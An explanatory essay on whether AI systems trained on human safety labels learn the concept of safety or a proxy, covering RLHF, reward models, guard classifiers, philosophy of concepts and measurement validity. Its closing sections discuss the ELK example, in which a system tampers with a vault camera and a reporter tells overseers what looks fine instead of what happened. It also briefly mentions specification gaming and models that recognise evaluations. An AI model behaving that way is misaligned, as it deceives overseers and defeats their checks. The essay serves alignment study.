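# Whether AI systems taught from human judgements and descriptions of safety learn the concept or a proxy for it

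## How systems learn safety from people, and what the question asks

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text. A model can predict text well and still give answers that could hurt someone, so developers train it further by having people indicate which answers are acceptable. These people have limited knowledge, work under time pressure and follow particular instructions. Researchers in AI safety therefore ask whether the model learns what these people were trying to describe or a proxy, meaning a measurable standard that agrees with the underlying idea in some cases and departs from it in others.

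An invented case shows how a rater can judge a harmful answer safe. A woman tells a chatbot that she takes an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic for her blood pressure, and asks what she can take for a sore back. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen with food, at the dose on the packet, and suggests seeing a doctor if the pain lasts. A rater with no medical training finds the answer clear, polite and careful, and marks it safe. But taking ibuprofen with those two kinds of drug can injure the kidneys, and the woman's kidneys are injured when she follows the advice.

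The *recorded label* is the judgement the rater gave, which was "safe". Her *considered judgement* is the one she would give with all the relevant information and time to reflect, which would be "unsafe". The *safety concept* is what she was trying to pick out when she used the word "safe", including in cases she would misjudge. She was trying to pick out answers that wouldn't hurt the woman with the bad back, not answers that look careful to someone who has never studied pharmacology, and she made a mistake. Philosophers can argue about whether the concept could differ even from the considered judgement, but the label can differ from the concept simply because the rater lacks a relevant fact.

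Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model this kind of mistake algebraically. Each feature of a behaviour contributes how strongly it is present times how much the evaluator values it, and the sum of these products is the behaviour's real worth to her. Her feedback is the same sum, but with the strengths she *believes* to be present. If she values clarity at 1 and kidney damage at −10, the ibuprofen answer is really worth 1 − 10 = −9, but she scores it 1 + 0 = 1. Her values are the same in both sums, and only her belief about the answer is wrong. Lang and Forré recall an early experiment in which evaluators watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, and so rewarded the wrong behaviour.

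### Labels, comparisons and written principles

Every label depends on a procedure that turns the concept of safety into data, such as a guideline or a question on a rater's screen. This procedure is called the *operationalisation*, and if it is flawed, even a perfectly informed rater can give labels that don't match the concept.

In the simplest procedure, people label single outputs. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that Meta built this way. Meta's in-house red team, staff who probe models for bad behaviour, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses as safe or unsafe under six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Mistaken medical advice fits none of these, so a pharmacist following the guidelines would have to mark the ibuprofen answer safe. The self-harm guideline can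 cause the opposite error, marking harmless replies as unsafe. When a user expresses an intent to self-harm, any reply without links to health resources counts as inappropriate, "even if entirely supportive". Inan and colleagues present their categories as a sample, not a complete list of risks. A later version, Llama Guard 4, has a rule that AI models should not provide professional medical advice (reproduced in *CourtGuard*, 2026). Read literally, this rule prohibits the ibuprofen answer, but it would also prohibit a correct one.

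Labels can also change during a project. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT at OpenAI. They first had raters judge whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how the output would be used. Raters instead answered narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class or contained violent content. The researchers call these "proxy criteria". The raters' form included a yes-or-no field for "gives harmful advice", which would cover the ibuprofen answer, but a rater would mark it only if they knew about the interaction. Raters also had a general instruction to skip cases they lacked the expertise to judge, which helps only when they recognise that they lack it.

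A comparison is easier for the rater, who sees two outputs and picks one. This suits goals that people can recognise more easily than define. But the better of two answers can still be a bad one, and the choice does not record that. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, make this criticism of the AI company Anthropic, which had an automated judge choose the "less harmful" of two responses. They also object that Anthropic's researchers mostly let their human raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Raters could then apply their own understanding of harm where a guideline would have limited it, but the resulting standard is harder to state.

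The third channel is written principles. Developers describe what is acceptable in a short policy or a long document such as a constitution, and the model learns from the text or consults it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with the older method, in which the classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from examples that people have labelled. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy as an input alongside the content they judge. Human labels still matter, however. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind these models, by rewarding it for matching the correct judgements of human experts, and found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy.

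### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers commonly use comparisons to shape a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). InstructGPT is the standard example. Lambert (2025) still builds his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, around its recipe, but notes that RLHF is now only one part of a longer process that also includes training on problems with checkable answers.

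Training begins with demonstrations. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers. Ouyang and colleagues then trained GPT-3, a text predictor from 2020, to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts.

Next, for each of some 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. To save money, the team had a single contractor judge most of the comparisons. During training, it prioritised helpfulness to the user, and it asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". The model was therefore trained on judgements that put these aims in a different order from the team's own.

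The team used the comparisons to train a second network, the *reward model*. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, which should be higher for answers the contractors would prefer.

In the last step the chatbot itself, which researchers at this stage call the policy, writes answers to about 31,000 prompts that carry no human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Leaving aside an optional extra term, the quantity it maximises is

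reward − β × log(new probability of the answer ÷ old probability of the answer)

where the old probability comes from the model trained on demonstrations and β sets the size of the penalty. An answer that has become far more probable than it was loses part of its reward. The penalty is there because an answer can score well on a learned standard while failing its purpose, which researchers call specification gaming, and the risk grows as the policy drifts from where it began.

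Nobody reads the answers during this step. The contractors' views on safety reach the policy only through the demonstrations and the reward model's scores. The team can collect comparisons of the new policy's answers and repeat the last two steps, though Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from the earlier models trained on demonstrations.

### What the reward model is trained to predict

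A ranking says which answer won, and the reward model has to produce a score. The link between them is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Suppose the ibuprofen answer scores 2.0, and an answer that tells the woman to ask a pharmacist before taking any ibuprofen scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1.5)) is about 0.82, so the reward model predicts that a rater will choose the ibuprofen answer about 82% of the time.

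The percentage depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%, so no particular score marks the line between safe and unsafe. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a loss, which for each pair is −log of the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose. The rater chose A, so the loss here is −log(0.82), or about 0.20. A reward model that got the medicine right and had the two scores reversed would give A a probability of only 18%, for a loss of about 1.70. Training would push this model away from the correct ranking and towards the rater's, because the loss takes account of the rater's choice but not of whether that choice was medically correct.

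When many raters compare the same two responses, the model learns to predict the share who prefer each one. If eight in ten prefer A, the average loss is smallest when A's score exceeds B's by log(0.8 ÷ 0.2), about 1.39, which corresponds to a prediction of 80% for A. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a high reward means that most people think the response is good.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict raters' choices by splitting their raters into five groups, training the models on four and testing them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the unfamiliar raters 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the raters they had trained on. This small drop is good evidence that the models had learned something the raters shared rather than the quirks of individuals. But both figures measure agreement with people who judged answers by reading them,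 so they don't show whether the raters were right.

A reward model could still learn the concept of harm rather than a proxy for it, and the loss does not rule this out. Raters recognise plenty of harm, so a model might predict their judgements well because it has learned what harm is.

### Automated judges and guard classifiers

Because human raters are slow and expensive, other models now do much of their work. Some developers prompt a language model to compare two answers as a rater would, a practice that Lambert traces to the cost of preference data. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an estimate that it costs a tenth as much as human ranking. Others train a *guard classifier*, a separate model like Llama Guard that labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe, often so that a chatbot's operator can block it. The automated judgement then becomes the recorded label, so the label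 depends on where the model got its standard. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a recent guard, takes the human labels for safe and unsafe from an older dataset "directly without modification" and uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to fill in the categories of harm that the dataset lacks. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team had several of its own earlier models vote on unlabelled examples and checked the result against a small set that people had annotated. The team then used the finished guard as a source of feedback to train another model. A chatbot trained this way may be learning from a few people's reading of a policy, passed on through several other models.

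An inherited standard is still one particular standard, as the Qwen team's results show. Their guard has a middle label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. Strict mode counts this content as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. The table gives the largest guard's F1 score on two public sets of prompts. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure, with 100 as a perfect match to the labels.

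| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |

A model with fixed weights scores better or worse depending on whose labels count as correct. Training data has a similar effect. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports training one guard design separately on three datasets, each of which produced the best guard on a different one of three test sets. The datasets also contain different kinds of prompt, so conflicting standards explain only part of that result, perhaps a small part. The Qwen comparison is cleaner evidence because the prompts in each row stay fixed and only the treatment of the disputed cases changes.

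### Representing the concept, acting on it, and being able to tell

To ask whether such a system "has learned safety" is to run three questions together.

One question is whether the system *represents* the concept, meaning that it holds internal information that tracks what is harmful, as distinct from what raters call harmful. A chatbot trained on medical textbooks may well encode that ibuprofen is risky with certain blood-pressure tablets, even if no rater ever marked down an answer for ignoring that risk.

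Another question is whether the system *acts* on the concept. The same chatbot may recommend the ibuprofen anyway, because training made such answers more probable. Conversely, a chatbot with no concept of harm, only a list of drug names, could have protected the woman with the bad back by refusing every question about medicines. But it would also refuse a parent who needs the right dose for a feverish child.

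The answers can differ even between models in the same pipeline. For example, the reward model might have learned only which responses read well to a layperson, while the chatbot it scores encodes the pharmacology.

It may also be hard to tell whether a system has learned the concept or a proxy. Ouyang and colleagues had this problem when they wanted to measure a model's honesty. They needed to compare what the model wrote with what it believed, but concluded that "we can't infer its beliefs", so they measured whether its statements were true instead. Even a substitute like that is hard to find for safety, because the usual check on an answer is another person's label. If the next rater also has no medical training, the ibuprofen answer will pass.

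## What the safety concept could be apart from human judgement

Calling the rater's label on the ibuprofen answer a mistake assumes that the answer's safety didn't depend on her label alone. If "safe" meant only "marked safe by a rater", the answer would have been safe, and a model trained on her labels would have no further concept to learn. Philosophers disagree about whether there is more to concepts like safety than the judgements people make with them, and two cases help test their views.

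Thalidomide, for example, went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors there and in dozens of other countries later prescribed it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Most of these doctors judged it safe. By the time the manufacturer withdrew it in Germany in late 1961, the drug had damaged the limbs and organs of thousands of babies.

The other case is hypothetical, and everyone in it agrees on the facts. An experienced climber asks a chatbot for a training plan so that he can climb a cliff alone without a rope. He and two raters all put his chance of dying at 1 in 100, and nobody else would be in danger. One rater marks the plan unsafe because it helps the climber risk his life, while the other marks it safe because the risk is his to take.

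### Concepts as measurements

Operationalism, the physicist Percy Bridgman's account of concepts, leaves the least for a proxy to miss. His laboratory produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before, and the existing gauges broke, so he had to ask what "pressure" meant where no instrument could measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) quotes his answer from 1927: "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations".

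For an operationalist, two different measurement procedures define two different concepts. Bridgman thought that the distance to a goalpost, which people can measure with a ruler, was strictly a different kind of thing from the distance to a star, which they can't. By the same reasoning, the labels behind Llama Guard and the labels behind InstructGPT measure two different things, even though both use the word "safe".

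Operationalism deals easily with the climber, because the plan is safe or unsafe under the guideline a developer writes on dangerous hobbies. It has much more difficulty with thalidomide, which passed the checks that its maker used in the 1950s. Doctors later counted the injured babies and discovered that the drug had been unsafe all along. Operationalism rules out that discovery, because on this view the count was a new procedure and so defined a new concept. The philosopher Donald Gillies made the general objection that if the procedure defines the concept, every procedure is automatically valid, and there is no point in asking whether it measures well. Bridgman himself conceded in 1938 that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

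He also suggested, more modestly, that two procedures may keep the same name if their results agree wherever both apply, and the objection doesn't refute this. Researchers can check whether safety labels from different procedures agree in this way, and often find that they don't.

### What suitable judges would say

A less drastic option is to tie safety to better judgements than the ones people happened to make. Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, explains the idea with colour, where something is red if, and only if, it would look red under normal conditions. The philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term *response-dependent* for such concepts in 1989. Applied to safety, an answer would be safe if, and only if, suitable judges in suitable conditions would judge it safe. The considered judgement, made with full information, is one way to define "suitable".

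This account correctly implies that thalidomide was unsafe in 1960, even though doctors didn't know what it did to embryos, because they would have called it unsafe if they had known. Everyone could be wrong at once because no one was in suitable conditions to judge it.

But we have to specify the suitable conditions without stipulating that the judges get it right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism* gives circularity as an example of this problem. A shape is circular if, and only if, perfect trackers of circularity would believe it circular in perfect conditions for tracking circularity. This is true only because such observers can't go wrong, and it doesn't make circularity depend on observers. Requiring "full information" comes close to the same mistake. With thalidomide, the relevant information is that the drug injures embryos, which was true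 whatever any judge thought. *Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, and self-knowledge*, a set of notes on the philosopher Crispin Wright, raises a similar problem about solid shapes. An observer has to look at an object from several sides, so the suitable conditions must include the object keeping its shape in the meantime, which presupposes that it has a shape independent of the observer's judgement.

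It also matters whether the judges are people as they are, idealised people or virtuous people. Anthropic's automated judge used something like a virtuous person as its standard. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, quote its instruction to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely say, and object that nobody has shown that these virtues lead to less harm. The ibuprofen answer supports their objection, since a wise and friendly person who knew no pharmacology might well have given it.

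More information would not settle the climber's case, because the raters already have all of it. Long reflection might lead them to agree. If it didn't, the account's verdict would depend on who was chosen to judge, and a panel of mountaineers might disagree with a panel of their parents.

### Harm that nobody notices

Realists about harm hold that whether something injures people doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, even an ideal judge's. Suppose a food additive shortens every life by a week, an effect too small for any feasible study to detect. Judges who knew everything people could find out would call it safe, and a realist would say they were wrong.

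Pettit describes a version of response-dependence that a realist can accept. "Red" may refer to a physical property, such as the way a surface reflects light, while people's impressions only explain how the word came to refer to it. Speakers who want to talk about the same thing learn to discount impressions formed in bad light. People could have learned the word "harm" in a similar way, from burns and broken bones. Their judgements would have fixed what the word refers to but would not settle every case, because the word would also apply to injuries that nobody has noticed.

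Realism is harder to defend in the climber's case, because nobody disputes what might happen to him. To call one of the raters mistaken, a realist has to claim that there is a fact about how much an adult's choice counts against the risk to his life. Some philosophers believe in such facts, but it is hard to see how to check one in a way both raters would accept.

Lang and Forré's sum of strengths times values shows exactly how the cases differ. Suppose both raters value helping the climber with his own project at 1. If one rater values death at −50, a 1 in 100 chance of it subtracts 0.5, and the plan scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the other values death at −200, the same chance subtracts 2, and the plan scores 1 − 2 = −1. The doctors who prescribed thalidomide had the wrong figure for how much injury the drug would cause. The two raters agree on every figure of that kind and differ only in their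 values, so a medical or statistical discovery need not bring their scores together.

A judgement of safety has a factual part, about what will happen and how likely it is, and an evaluative part, about what counts as harm and how much of it is acceptable. Everyone can be wrong about the factual part, so a proxy that matches human judgement can still be wrong about it. The evaluative part may have no right answer beyond what people would conclude after reflection. A model could still get that answer wrong, for example by copying a tired rater's snap reactions or by learning one group's values when its developers wanted another's.

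### A word without settled content

The word "safe" may also have no settled meaning for a model to learn. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, argue this about a related word, "alignment", which roughly means making AI behave as people want. They borrow the term "empty signifier" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, who used it for words that can rally very different people because they lack a fixed meaning. Hardly anyone objects to alignment in principle, but once a company hires raters and writes guidelines, particular people have to decide which behaviours count.

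The word "safety" is imprecise in some of the same ways. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) finds at least three senses of "AI safety" in the literature it reviews. Some work is about hateful, sexual or otherwise harmful content, some is about whether users can trick a model into producing what it should refuse, and some is about whether a model with access to tools can be led into committing fraud or leaking private data. The ibuprofen answer fits none of these senses, unless it counts as misinformation.

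However, Kirk and colleagues don't think every interpretation is acceptable. They expect people to agree about extreme cases and disagree at the margins, and they cite an eighteenth-century Polish reference book that defined a horse by remarking that everyone can see what one is. Thalidomide was a similarly obvious case once the injuries were known, and anyone who still called it safe for pregnant women would have misunderstood the word.

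The climber is a borderline case, and for such cases Kirk and colleagues want developers to disclose which of two kinds of data they are collecting. A *prescriptive* project gives raters detailed rules that express one belief, and treats disagreement as error. A *descriptive* project lets raters interpret the terms themselves, and treats disagreement as information about people. Google collected prescriptive data for LaMDA, an early chatbot, and defined safety by its own company principles. A model trained on those labels could at best learn Google's view of the climber, while one trained on descriptive labels could at best learn the views of the raters Google hired.

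### Testing a measure of something unobserved

Psychologists faced this measurement problem long before AI researchers did. They can't observe anxiety directly, so they can't check a questionnaire against the true amount of it. A test has *construct validity* if it measures the unobserved attribute, or construct, that it was intended to measure. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed assessing this by checking whether the test's scores relate to other things as a theory of the attribute predicts. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied the approach to computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021).

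*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes several kinds of evidence that bear on this. A test should cover the relevant domain, so a safety test needs medical questions. Its scores should correlate closely with other measures of the same construct, less closely with measures of different constructs, and predict what happens in real use. Consistent results are necessary but not enough, since a hundred raters could agree on the ibuprofen answer and all be wrong.

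In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues, including Jacobs and Wallach, applied two of these checks to 56 benchmarks, the standard test sets that researchers use to compare models. Of these, 39 concerned safety. The team ran 53 models on each benchmark and compared the resulting rankings. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model near the top of one should be near the top of the other. But rankings on benchmarks for the same safety concept were often weakly correlated. Rankings on BBQ, a popular bias test, matched rankings on reasoning tests better than rankings on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model.

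Weak correlations have more than one explanation, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the benchmarks may be poor measures, or they may be good measures of different things that share a name. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) asks the more basic question of whether the construct exists at all. HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, can measure "harmful refusal" only if such a trait exists and causes the model's responses. A model might refuse to explain bomb-making but readily write phishing emails, and an average over both would then not measure any single trait.

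Strong correlations can mislead too. Two doctors in 1960 would probably have agreed about thalidomide, and their agreement would have looked like good evidence for their method. The birth defects exposed the error because they didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the drug. Outcomes can expose errors about the factual part of safety in the same way, at least in principle. But the climber's fall wouldn't show that either rater was wrong, because both already knew he might fall.

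Safety tests rarely come close to measuring outcomes, even where that would help. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68% of the benchmarks it reviewed rely on single, isolated exchanges with a model. Such exchanges can't show whether a model takes account of a woman's blood-pressure tablets if she mentions them at the start of a conversation and asks about her back ten messages later.

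### How the procedure changes the label

Some datasets label the user's request and others label the whole exchange. A user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi has sent a malicious prompt, but if the model declines and offers help with the user's own network, the exchange is safe. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how far the two kinds of label differ. They took 6,000 prompts that existing datasets had labelled malicious or benign and had seven models answer each one. Two people read 1,050 of the exchanges and judged whether the response complied with a malicious intent.

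| Labels compared | Agreement | Agreement expected by luck | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person and second person | 92.57% | about 78% | 0.664 |
| Prompt label and first person | 61.05% | about 49% | 0.238 |
| Prompt label and second person | 57.43% | about 49% | 0.170 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck, which matters here because harmful exchanges were rare. The two people marked 161 and 103 exchanges harmful, or 15.3% and 9.8%. If each had scattered those marks at random, both would have marked the same exchange harmful about 1.5% of the time and safe about 76.4% of the time, for a total of 77.87%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that they covered:

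(92.57 − 77.87) ÷ (100 − 77.87) = 0.664

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The figure of 93% therefore somewhat overstates how well the two people agreed. Their totals imply that both marked 93 exchanges harmful and that another 78 were marked by only one of them, so they agreed on just over half of the exchanges that either considered harmful.

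The prompt labels did much worse, mainly because the models gave safe responses to prompts labelled malicious. But the gap also reflects what the labels mean, as well as the difference between judging requests and judging exchanges. About 84% of the malicious prompts came from datasets in which the label means a prompt injection, text that tries to override a model's instructions. The rest came from a dataset of harmful requests. An injection that makes a chatbot abandon its task and write a poem is correctly labelled malicious in the first sense but does no harm. Mishra and colleagues note the two meanings. Their result is strong evidence that the existing prompt labels can't replace labels on exchanges, but weaker evidence about how much judging requests instead of exchanges matters by itself.

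Two sets of safety labels can also disagree without either being wrong. *CourtGuard* describes an audit that re-judged samples from several safety datasets under one common policy. Some labels changed, and the audit attributes many of the changes to policy differences or borderline cases rather than errors in the original labels.

Raters don't always keep to the question they are asked. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, had 637 people rate AI-generated images for harm and invited them to comment. The instructions were to prioritise the image, but many judged the prompt as well. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Some treated a distorted face as a sign of harm, though the instructions didn't cover image quality.

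The same people gave different scores for harm to themselves and harm to others. On a scale from 0 to 4, White raters averaged 0.70 for how harmful they found the images and 1.04 for how harmful they thought others would find them. Black raters averaged 1.09 and 1.23. A score for others is partly a prediction, so it can be wrong in a way that a report of one's own reaction can't. If "others" meant the other raters, the predictions were too high, because every ethnic group's average prediction was above the average harm that all raters reported for themselves. But the question didn't define "others", and some comments mention people with past trauma.

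Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tested the effect of the written definition more directly by having one model, GPT-5.4, label the same 392 conversations under six definitions of each kind of harm, including OpenAI's and Meta's. The choice of definition made little difference for hate speech, where any two sets of labels differed on 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000. For non-violent crime, they differed on 209 to 587 per 1,000. Since only the definitions changed, the differences come almost entirely from their wording.

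Berlin and Swanda, who work on AI security at Cisco, recommend much longer definitions that settle disputed cases in advance. Their definition of harassment is over 300 lines long. With the long definitions, the strongest models disagreed on fewer than 3 in 1,000 everyday chatbot conversations. With a one-paragraph definition, models disagreed on as many as 66 in 1,000. People found the long definitions harder to apply. On non-violent crime, three human raters failed to agree unanimously on 301 conversations per 1,000, while three models failed to agree on 84. The long definitions make labels more consistent, but if a definition settles a case wrongly, everyone who follows it will mislabel that case.

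Using several judges also requires a rule for combining their votes into one label. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compares such rules on the same votes from three automated judges. If one judge labels a model's response to a harmful request as a refusal and two label it as compliance, a majority rule records compliance. An "any-vote" rule records a refusal, because it gives the desirable label if even one judge chose it. For the smallest models in the study, safety results looked better under the any-vote rule than under the majority rule.

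Other rules drop the disputed cases. *BabelSafe* (2026) describes a dataset that keeps an item only if at least four of five models give it the same label. That probably makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it could remove the climber's case. Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2024), in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, studied safety labels from a demographically diverse set of raters. They found that the labels contradicted one another, and that existing ways of combining them didn't remove the contradictions and hid differences between groups.

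A majority vote also affects the two kinds of disagreement differently. Polling more doctors in 1960 would not have revealed the danger of thalidomide, because they shared a systematic error, one that raters predictably make in the same kind of case. In the climber's case, a vote of six to four produces the label "unsafe", just as a vote of ten to nothing would, so training a model on that label alone leaves out the view of the four raters who thought he was entitled to take the risk.

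## Why fitting the labels does not show what was learned

A developer could try to avoid mistaken labels by training only on cases that raters can check. Raters without medical training would still judge whether an answer encourages drunk driving, but they would skip the ibuprofen answer and any others that require knowledge of pharmacology. Even if every remaining label matched the safety concept, a model that reproduced them all might still have learned something else.

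The argument for this has three premises:

1. On the cases that raters can check, their judgement agrees with the concept.
2. Training uses only those cases.
3. The training loss depends only on how well a rule's outputs match the labels for those cases.

If all three hold, any two rules that classify the checked cases the same way have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. "Unsafe if it would injure someone" and "unsafe if a rater would see the danger" are two such rules. Both fit the data perfectly, but they classify the ibuprofen answer differently. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, because the evidence doesn't determine which of several theories is true.

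Many different rules always fit the same labels. If training leaves out only ten cases, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to mark them "safe" or "unsafe", and all 1,024 resulting rules fit the training labels equally well. Most of these rules are absurd, such as one that gets every labelled case right and judges the rest by whether the answer has an odd number of words. No realistic training process would find that rule, so counting the rules that fit doesn't prove much. Their number is worrying only if training could plausibly produce one of the wrong ones.

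Testing the finished model has the same problem. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite set of tests may not show which hypothesis about a model's alignment is correct, because different hypotheses can predict the same behaviour on the tests and different behaviour elsewhere. It assumes that such hypotheses exist and that the model responds to signs that it is being evaluated. But even a model that can't recognise a test could pass every question its testers know how to mark without having learned the concept of safety.

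### The diamond in the vault

The best-known example of a plausible wrong rule is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The paper describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery, most of it too complicated for the owner to operate. The core of the system is a *predictor*, a network that takes the current camera view and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos like those.

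The search might find actions that tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after a thief has taken it. The predicted video would look fine, so the owner would approve them. But the predictor could only predict that video correctly by also predicting the tampering. Its internal state therefore contains information that would change the owner's mind but that the video doesn't show. Getting a system to report such information is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

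The obvious approach is to train a *reporter*, an additional part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The owner trains it on simple cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and people can tell exactly what happened from the video and the AI's actions. If the weak AI tampers with the camera, it does so too clumsily to fool anyone. The owner hopes that a reporter that gets these cases right will also answer honestly about plans that nobody can follow.

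To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the owner and the predictor each reason with a network of linked variables, but that the variables differ. The owner's network has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. A *direct translator* is a reporter that translates the predictor's variables into the owner's. It finds the diamond among the points and gives the owner's name for its location. A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, and works out what the owner would conclude from them.

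| What happens | In the training data? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | Yes | No | No |
| The thief takes it after undetectable tampering | No | No | Yes |

The reporters differ only in the last row. The training data has no such cases, so both reporters get a perfect score and the loss does not favor the translator.

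Christiano and colleagues claim only that nobody has shown that training wouldn't produce the human simulator. They want a method that works however the predictor reasons, so they reject a proposal as soon as they can describe one coherent case in which it fails. Their counterexamples are therefore evidence that failure is possible, but not that it is likely. At the time, Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that a method meeting this standard exists.

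They also cover only questions with a plain factual answer. A perfect direct translator could have reported that thalidomide injures embryos, but it couldn't settle whether the climber's plan is safe.

### When the labels contain mistakes

The two reporters fit perfect labels equally well, but the human simulator can fit better when some labels are wrong. Suppose raters label 10,000 answers about medicines and wrongly mark 100 of them safe because they involve drug interactions the raters have never heard of. The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels. Assuming the model has the pharmacology right, a reporter that translates what the model represents about the drugs matches only 9,900, and training penalizes it for the other 100 even though its answers to them are correct.

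The loss, again −log of the probability given to the recorded label, shows how large the difference is. If both rules give their own verdicts a probability of 99%, the average losses are

simulator: −log(0.99) ≈ 0.010

translator: 0.99 × (−log(0.99)) + 0.01 × (−log(0.01)) ≈ 0.056

The translator's loss is more than five times the simulator's, even though the translator is right about every drug. More labels from the same raters wouldn't help, because 100,000 labels would contain about 1,000 such mistakes. The simulator has this advantage only if the mistakes follow a pattern it can learn, as systematic errors do, because it couldn't predict which labels came from a rater's finger slipping.

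If something else about training favoured the translator, training could still produce it despite a few wrong labels. For example, a penalty on human simulation that counted as much as 30 wrong labels would outweigh 20 of them but not 100. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if an honest reporter needs only 10,000 examples, training could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000, whereas the rate in the medicine example is 1 in 100.

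They think developers could reduce mistakes to that level. Training could count an answer as wrong only when a person is confident that another answer is better, and an automated critic could point out how that person might be mistaken. A critic that mentioned kidney damage would probably make the rater unsure about the ibuprofen answer, and the developer could then leave it out, but the concept and the proxy would then fit the labels equally well again.

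### Trying to break the tie

One way to distinguish the two reporters is to get correct labels for harder cases. In the vault, a trusted person could operate the machinery, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks for 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer would get this case wrong, while the direct translator would get it right.

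However, a reporter could simulate a more thorough person who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter would fit the operator's labels and still miss an attack based on a property of transistors that no human understands. Similarly, pharmacists hired as raters would catch the ibuprofen answer but miss a drug interaction that pharmacists have yet to discover.

Other proposals keep the same labels but change what training rewards, so that the two reporters no longer score the same. A developer could, for instance, penalise complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator only needs a dictionary between two sets of variables. If the model of human reasoning takes 1,000 lines of code and the dictionary takes 200, the penalty favours the translator. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's way of representing the world gets further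 from ours. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or physical fields, a definition of "a person in the room" might take 5,000 lines, and the same penalty would then favour the human simulator.

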